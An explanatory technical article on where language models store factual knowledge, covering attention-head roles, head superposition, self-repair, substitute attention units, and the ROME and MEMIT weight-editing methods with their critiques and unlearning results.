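In Pythia 6.9B, relation heads often raise the right answer above others of its type, even though they attend only to the relation. For example, L26H6 raises "basketball" most when the prompt is about Michael Jordan and "soccer" most when it is about David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport", where L26H6 read them. To test this, they blocked all attention from the relation's tokens to the subject. L26H6 then raised the same set of sports for every player.

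Splitting a head's output by source token therefore shows which tokens the head read the information from, but the information may have originated at other tokens. In the 2.8B model, too, some facts about the subject reach the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked most of this flow, the right answer's rank in the part of mixed heads' output that came from the relation's tokens fell by an average of 167 places. Nearly all of that average came from one case, L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt. The average drop across the other 17 cases was nine places.

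The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, so small models may best fit the simple division between heads that supply the subject's attributes and heads that supply the type of answer.

### One head, several jobs

The labels also depend on which prompts the researchers use. When Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, L21H9, a subject head for sports, also raised "beer", "gun" and "stock". It returns "fight" when applied to the Colosseum. L18H25 is among the more important heads for sports and countries, but it mostly raises words for transport and things people consume. The researchers think it matters for sports partly because some words have two meanings, such as "Golf", which is also a car.

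*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had identified a head that helps count the characters in a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Its activations for the three jobs form separate clusters. Among years, the head attends strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor an analysis of its features had revealed.

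Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches the role inferred from a narrow task. Calling L23H22 the head for a landmark's country would similarly be misleading, because it also promotes languages and nationalities.

### Attention head superposition

If one head does several jobs and one job involves several heads, heads may be the wrong units to study. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary research notes. They suggested that a layer can perform more attention tasks than it has heads, and called this attention head superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features.

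Some skip-trigrams share a source token, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single attention head can't store both without errors. When small one-layer transformers were trained on more of these skip-trigrams than they had heads, they spread each one over at least two heads.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a model with only two heads can solve the task. Head 0 always attends to the current token and promotes the word that would complete the phrase, such as "mind" after "in". If "keep" is present, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output, so the two cancel. Since two heads can handle many such phrases without error, the researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the right description.

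Chughtai and colleagues give a simpler theoretical example, in which two heads, X and Y, perform three tasks. Suppose that task A is to name a country's capital, B its language and C its currency. When a head attends to the country, it always writes the same thing:

X writes A + 2B − 2C

Y writes A − 2B + 2C

The model needs only to control which heads attend to the country:

| The prompt asks for | Heads that attend | Sum |
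|---|---|---|
| A, the capital | X and Y | 2A |
| B, the language | X | A + 2B − 2C |
| C, the currency | Y | A − 2B + 2C |

The right answer has the highest score in every row. On a question about the capital of France, head X alone would rank "French" above "Paris", and head Y alone would rank "euro" first. Together they give only "Paris", but someone who examined either head by itself would misunderstand its role.

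Chughtai and colleagues began their project hoping to find such cases. Factual recall looked promising because a model learns many more kinds of fact than it has heads. But the scheme works only if the relation determines which heads attend to the subject. In Pythia 2.8B, most subject heads attend to the subject whatever the relation, so they concluded that this form of superposition does not explain recall there. Their result doesn't rule out other ways of sharing a task among heads, such as adding up imperfect contributions.

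### Self-repair

Ablation can understate how much a component matters, because later parts of the model may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. It compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let all later layers recompute their outputs.

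For most layers, removing the layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer normally adds to it, even though removal should also disrupt the layers that use its output. In one example, when the researchers disabled attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that normally adds 2 to the answer's logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

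The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain this resilience. The researchers conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, so that a model benefits from being able to work without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to individual heads and ordinary text in several model families. They define

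self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of the compensation needs no response from other heads or MLPs. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final hidden state by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the hidden state, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything else in the sum counts for more:

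change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation alone has offset 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

They also found that self-repair varies greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model barely compensates for a removed head, and sometimes it overcompensates, so that removing a helpful head improves the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor. If ablating a head has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the head plays no part in recalling a fact.

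Deleting only the direct contributions, as Chughtai and colleagues did, avoids this problem but leaves out everything a head does through later layers. It also assumes that each contribution reaches the output intact, which can mislead even when nobody intervenes on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers is about −0.2, so if the two outputs have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

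This pattern is absent at the start of training and grows during pretraining. The direct contributions still sum to the final logit, but the next layer may undo part of a head's large positive contribution. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, and the researchers did not test Pythia, so we don't know how much it matters for the Colosseum example.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

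Several groups have tried to find units with clearer meanings than heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a substitute for each attention layer, which they call low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It has far more heads than the original, but each one can write in only a single direction. The activation of unit h at the current position is

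z_h = Σ_j A_hj (w_h · x_j)

where A_hj is its attention to position j and w_h is the one direction that it reads. Multiplying z_h by the unit's output direction gives its contribution. Only the most active units count at each token, and training pushes their sum towards the original layer's output. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32 heads, with 128 active.

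To measure how understandable the units are, the researchers had GPT-4o describe what each unit responds to and then predict its behaviour from the description. Lorsa scored better than sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. In tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa failed to reproduce about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output.

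He and colleagues then traced each unit to the original heads it came from. About half of the units in Pythia-160M came mainly from one head. A quarter needed two heads to account for 90% of their output, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. However, they say in the main text that only about 25% of units are spread across several heads, which fits this breakdown only if "several" means three or more.

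Their clearest example of units working together is arithmetic. On "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B carry the number 36 to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Even these smaller units each hold only part of the information, much as subject and relation heads do for the Colosseum. The examples also include a unit for Apple and its products, but He and colleagues did not break down the recall of individual facts.

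Lorsa also leaves much of the original problem in place. Its units are not fully independent, because groups of 64 units for Pythia and 128 for Llama share the weights that determine where they attend. Most units are inactive, a problem the researchers also found with sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) may point to a reason. It reports that the combined output of a layer's heads occupies relatively few dimensions, and presents this as a challenge for methods of this kind.

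In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe trying a similar substitute layer. It produced some interpretable heads, but they could not resolve difficulties in training it. They had more success with multi-token transcoders, which keep the original attention patterns. Each transcoder feature has its own weight for every head in the layer, so several heads can carry the feature together.

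This design let them test for superposition. They trained a second version in which a single head had to carry each feature. At the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first, and it more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. In another experiment, they trained sparse autoencoders on the information that heads carry in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. Jermyn and colleagues see this as significant evidence that some attention features span several layers, which a method like Lorsa would miss because it replaces one layer at a time. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers text in general, not facts specifically.

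### Facts in the choice of where to attend

Transcoders of this kind take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address that question. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the hidden states at two positions. If those hidden states are sums of features f_m and g_n, the score is

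Σ_m Σ_n f_mᵀ W_QK g_n

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. Apart from bias and error terms, every pair of features makes its own contribution, and researchers can list the largest ones. They can also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one token and a feature at another.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the color word to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. There was no clear sign that the model first recalled the banana's color and then compared it with the one in the question. When the researchers replaced the "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of a single such head could also change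 the answer.

Under the attention view, researchers look for facts only in what a head writes, but here the link between bananas and yellow affects where the head attends. However, the task was to check a stated fact, and recalling one may work differently.

Other experiments in the same study required changing many more heads. To stop the model from repeating a name from earlier in the text, the researchers had to change features in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads start to attend when earlier ones stop.

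*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes the space in which an attention head compares tokens and splits it into a few interpretable parts. It then calculates how much each part contributes to the attention scores and how much remains unexplained. Its two main examples concern semantic categories and the binding of items to one another, not facts learned in training.

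Luger and colleagues came closer to stored facts by studying a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to places. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because a country's query vector has an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities, and about zero with those of cities elsewhere.

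The head therefore depends on information about which cities belong to which country, but it may not store that information itself. In the hidden states it reads, a country and its own cities already have a positive similarity, averaging 0.17, and the head's matrices reverse the sign. Earlier layers or the embeddings could have supplied the pairing. On ordinary text, the head often behaves in ways this rule doesn't explain, and Luger and colleagues think they have identified only part of what it does.

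## Whether editing a fact shows where it was stored

Editing a model's weights seems to test storage more directly than patching its activations. If changing a few weights makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome however the question is worded, while its answers about other landmarks stay the same, that suggests the fact was stored in those weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* made this argument for MLPs. Its editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one MLP layer. Critics mostly accept that such edits work but dispute whether they show where the fact was stored.

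### The rank-one edit

In ROME's associative memory, the MLP's second weight matrix W turns a key k (the neurons' activations at the subject's last token) into the MLP's output, v = Wk. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys that training has stored, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that W fits these pairs with the smallest possible total squared error, ‖WK − V‖², which implies

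W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edit needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v* for the key k* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, give

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from this one and writing C for K Kᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ, so

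Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The value of Λ follows from the constraint. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

Every other key's output therefore shifts along the same line, by an amount that depends on the key. Of all the matrices that map k* to v*, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys.

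Nobody knows which keys a real model has stored, so the researchers estimated C from the model's activations on Wikipedia text. They calculated k* by putting various short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the resulting keys. For v*, they used gradient descent to search for an MLP output at the subject's last token that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the objective discourages changes to how the model continues a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower is a". None of these steps involves looking for the old answer in the weights.

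### A two-dimensional example

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. The edit should map k* = (1, 0) to v* = (0, 1). The current output is (1, 0), so v* − Wk* = (−1, 1), and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1. Writing each matrix row by row, the update is

Ŵ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

The new matrix maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still maps the perpendicular key (0, 1) to itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which also used to map to itself, now maps to (0, 0.6 + 0.8) = (0, 1.4). Its overlap with k* is 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. If the first direction stands for Paris and the second for Rome, a subject that pointed partly to each now points only to Rome.

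The matrix C can limit this damage. Suppose the layer has stored many keys near (0.6, 0.8), so that C has the value 10 in that direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. After the same edit, (0.6, 0.8) returns about (0.51, 0.89), much closer to its old value than before. But (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, now returns about (0.64, 0.36). The update protects the directions that the layer uses most by making larger changes in those it uses rarely.

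A very small denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* can also damage the model by making the update very large. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica. The denominator and the size of the update were both about a thousand times outside their usual range, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. Such collapses occur when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. An edit to Germany in the middle of a prompt did no comparable harm.

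### Results for ROME and MEMIT

The CounterFact dataset pairs each true fact with a false replacement, such as moving the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. An edit succeeds if the model then gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". The dataset also tests rewordings of the prompt, and related subjects, such as other organisations based in Ankara, whose answers should stay the same. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports these success rates for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 facts:

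| Method | Original prompt | Rewordings | Related subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the model's answers about many related subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed on new wordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. Editing knowledge neurons, the small sets of neurons that Dai and colleagues had identified in BERT, barely changed the model's answers.

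The researchers then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and its edits carried over best to rewordings at layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had highlighted. They took this match as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. On their project page, they describe individual memories as "rank-one slices of parameter space".

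ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Instead of requiring an exact match for each new pair, MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new pairs:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to a layer's matrix, K₁ contains the new keys, R is the gap between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ is the counterpart of C for the old keys. In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8. The first of these layers supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest.

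After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. The model still answered correctly about related subjects in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave about 50% on all three measures, the same as choosing at random between the original and edited answers. ROME's performance had begun to fall at 32 edits.

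MEMIT also causes damage when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied it to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the score for related subjects declined steadily, although GPT-J forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

MEMIT's results show that six MLP layers can store thousands of new associations. They are much weaker evidence of where the old ones were stored, because 10,000 insertions would probably also succeed in layers that had plenty of spare capacity.

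### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

The match between ROME and causal tracing was a match between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues checked whether it holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit as

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

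where P is the probability of the new, false answer. They also measured how much of the true answer's lost probability causal tracing recovered at each layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time.

Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger traces there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

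One weakness of this comparison is that nearly all the edits worked. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. However, Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on rewordings or related subjects, and when they used another dataset or GPT-2 XL. The high scores also weaken the original argument, because if ROME can change a fact at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

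Inserting a false answer may be the wrong task for this comparison, so the researchers also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and replacing it with the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject. They also trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which imitates causal tracing. They repeated these tasks with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was strongest in the version trained with noise, but even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

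### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit can outweigh a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to the logit of "Paris". If an edit at layer 6 adds 12 to the logit of "Rome", the model answers "Rome", although the weights in layers 16 to 20 have not changed. Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store any given fact and that training happens to use some of them. They acknowledge that rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, so one would expect the layer at which information enters to matter.

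Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way an intervention can mislead. Changing an activation along one direction can alter the answer by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model does not normally use to distinguish the inputs being compared.

Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose the first number in a hidden state differs between landmarks but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is always zero. The hidden state is (1, 0) for a landmark in Paris and (−1, 0) for one in Rome. Neither number by itself explains the model's answer, so the real mechanism must be elsewhere. If we patch only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, copying it from the Rome run into the Paris run, the result is (0, −1). The second number was 0 in both original runs but is now −1, so the output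 changes. A researcher could easily conclude that the diagonal direction represents a landmark's city.

Makelov and colleagues connect this effect to rank-one edits and suggest that it explains the mismatch between localization and editing. This explanation fits ROME, whose search for v* accepts any vector that produces the new answer, including one that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Hochman and colleagues propose instead that the subject's hidden state has to pass through several steps, and that an edit can succeed at any of them, wherever the fact is stored.

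### The "loud fact" objection

Critics of ROME also argue that it leaves the old fact in place and adds a stronger one that overrides it. Much of the evidence comes from *But is it really in Rome*, a 2022 LessWrong post by Thibodeau, who tested edits mostly in GPT-2. After an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model mentioned Rome when writing about the tower much more often than it had mentioned Paris. In one case it completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome."

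Loud facts can also affect unrelated subjects. The post cites a project in which researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model output "Rome".

The edits also depended heavily on the subject's exact name. When Thibodeau changed Jeff Bezos's native language to French, the model answered French whenever the prompt contained his name, but Spanish when the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon". An edit about where cheese comes from didn't change the answers for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it sometimes changed them for "cheddar" and other cheeses. Overlap between the keys would explain this, as with (0.6, 0.8) in the example above.

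Benz and colleagues found that an edited fact can emerge at an earlier layer than the original. When GPT-2 XL processes "Elon Musk was born in", the first token related to South Africa enters the logit lens's top ten at layer 39. After they changed his birthplace to Germany with an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If the edit had only rewritten the old association, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that inserted facts follow a different route through the model. Edits can also leave a recognisable trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal the edited layer.

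ROME's defenders have several replies. An associative memory with the Eiffel Tower as its key should not be expected to change its answers about Rome or Paris, which have their own keys. The loudness may also come from the choice of v*, because the search keeps raising the new answer's probability past the old answer's level. Thibodeau also found the effect less clear when he tried places other than Rome.

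The objection is also wrong about the edited layer. The constraint Ŵk* = v* replaces the layer's old output for k*, so if the whole fact had been stored there, the edit would have nothing left to drown out. The old fact can survive only in other layers or under keys that differ from k*. The strength of the edit's effect doesn't by itself show that the old fact survives, and Thibodeau himself concluded that we still don't know where the knowledge is stored.

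### Editing attention instead of MLPs

If attention heads store facts, editing their weights should work at least as well as editing an MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested this in GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, the centre of the late attention effect in causal tracing. The researchers limited how much each weight could change.

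The attention edit and ROME, which edits MLP weights, both made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome on the original prompt. When asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the attention-edited model called it a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. When asked what the tower stands opposite, the attention-edited model answered the Eiffel Tower itself, and the ROME-edited model answered St. Peter's Basilica. The researchers concluded that the MLP edit had changed the model's knowledge about the tower, while the attention edit had changed only its output after a particular phrase.

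The two edits used different methods as well as different components, which makes the comparison less clear. Limited fine-tuning also generalised poorly when the researchers applied it to MLP weights, succeeding on only 48.7% of rewordings. A fairer test would apply a rank-one edit to a head's OV circuit, or the same fine-tuning to both components. Choosing layer 33 also favours the MLP view, because heads that late may read out facts without storing them. It would be better to test the early attention layers that seem to matter in Qwen models.

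### Does localization help remove facts?

An edit can override a fact even if it misses where the fact is stored, but removing a fact that way should be harder. The goal of unlearning is to remove something a model has learned, such as private data, so that even a determined user can't recover it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares two ways of choosing which weights to change. The first is to select components with a large effect on the output, using causal tracing or a faster approximation, attribution patching. The second is to select the MLP layers where the model looks up the fact. For facts about athletes, the researchers used probes to find these layers in three models, much as Nanda and colleagues had.

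They expected edits to the lookup layers to be more robust. If an edit only blocks the heads that extract the sport, the information remains in the hidden state, and an attacker may find another way to extract it. Unlearning in the lookup layers did hold up better under new question formats and attempts to retrain the model on the lost facts. This is better evidence for storage in early MLPs than a successful insertion, because overriding a fact would not by itself make it hard to relearn. But researchers had already studied the lookup of these facts in detail, and the test would be hard to repeat for every fact in a model.

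*LACUNA* (2026) cites 2025 research by Hase and colleagues, which found that the success of unlearning, like that of editing, did not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods select. It also points out that many tests are circular because they use one attribution method to decide where a fact is stored and then score other methods against that answer. Such tests measure only whether the methods agree.

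*LACUNA* avoids this by choosing the storage location in advance. It selects individual parameters to hold certain knowledge before the model sees the data, so researchers can check whether an unlearning method targets the right ones. They can't check this in an ordinary language model, because the storage location isn't known. The drawback is that ordinary training doesn't confine facts to chosen parameters and may store them in several places at once, so a method that finds deliberately confined knowledge may still miss facts learned in the usual way.

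### Damage to related facts

On the embedding view, changing one fact should often disturb others, because a single vector's position encodes many relationships. In the earlier example of a geometric memory, the vectors are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower, (0.8, 0.6) for Paris and (0.28, 0.96) for France. To cut the tower's link to Paris without changing the length of the tower's vector, an editor has to move that vector to (−0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). This unintentionally changes the tower's score with France from 0.28 to 0.60 or −0.60.

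*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studied how editing one fact damages a model's knowledge of others, using transformers trained on a synthetic set of connected entities where some facts follow from others. Editing one fact also distorted the hidden states of other entities, breaking up the arrangement that had let the model infer facts it had not seen in training. The model got worse at both recalling other facts and reasoning about them. The researchers call this representation shattering, and they saw similar distortions in pretrained language models.

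These experiments support the idea that the arrangement of hidden states matters for recall, but they don't show that the input embeddings store the facts. The edits changed MLP weights, which help produce those hidden states. The two-dimensional example shows that an associative memory would also suffer some damage of this kind, because any key that overlaps with k* receives part of the change. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to check whether the damage depends on the overlap between keys or on the connections between entities.

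Not every version of the embedding view predicts widespread damage. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small models, each relation had its own part of the subject's embedding, and changing one part mostly left the other answers intact. An edit is therefore more likely to damage related facts if memory is geometric and connected entities share directions than if embeddings keep each answer separate.

### What a successful edit establishes

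A successful and selective ROME edit shows two things about the layer it changes. The layer's input at the subject's last token must distinguish that subject from most others, or the edit would spread to them. Later layers must also be able to turn the layer's output into an answer to differently worded questions. A layer that stores facts needs both properties, but a layer that contributed nothing to the original fact could have them too. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where the hidden states carry information, as tracing does, is different from finding where an edit to the weights can alter the answer.

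Failed edits are no easier to interpret, because an edit can target the right location and still fail if the method is wrong. Park and Jo found that MEMIT worked best in the same early-to-middle MLPs in masked diffusion models as in standard models. But when the new answer was several tokens long, edits to the diffusion models failed far more often. They failed because MEMIT calculates the new value as if every token of the answer were still masked, while the model reveals the tokens over several steps. When Park and Jo included partly revealed answers in the calculation, they recovered most of the lost performance while still editing the same layers.
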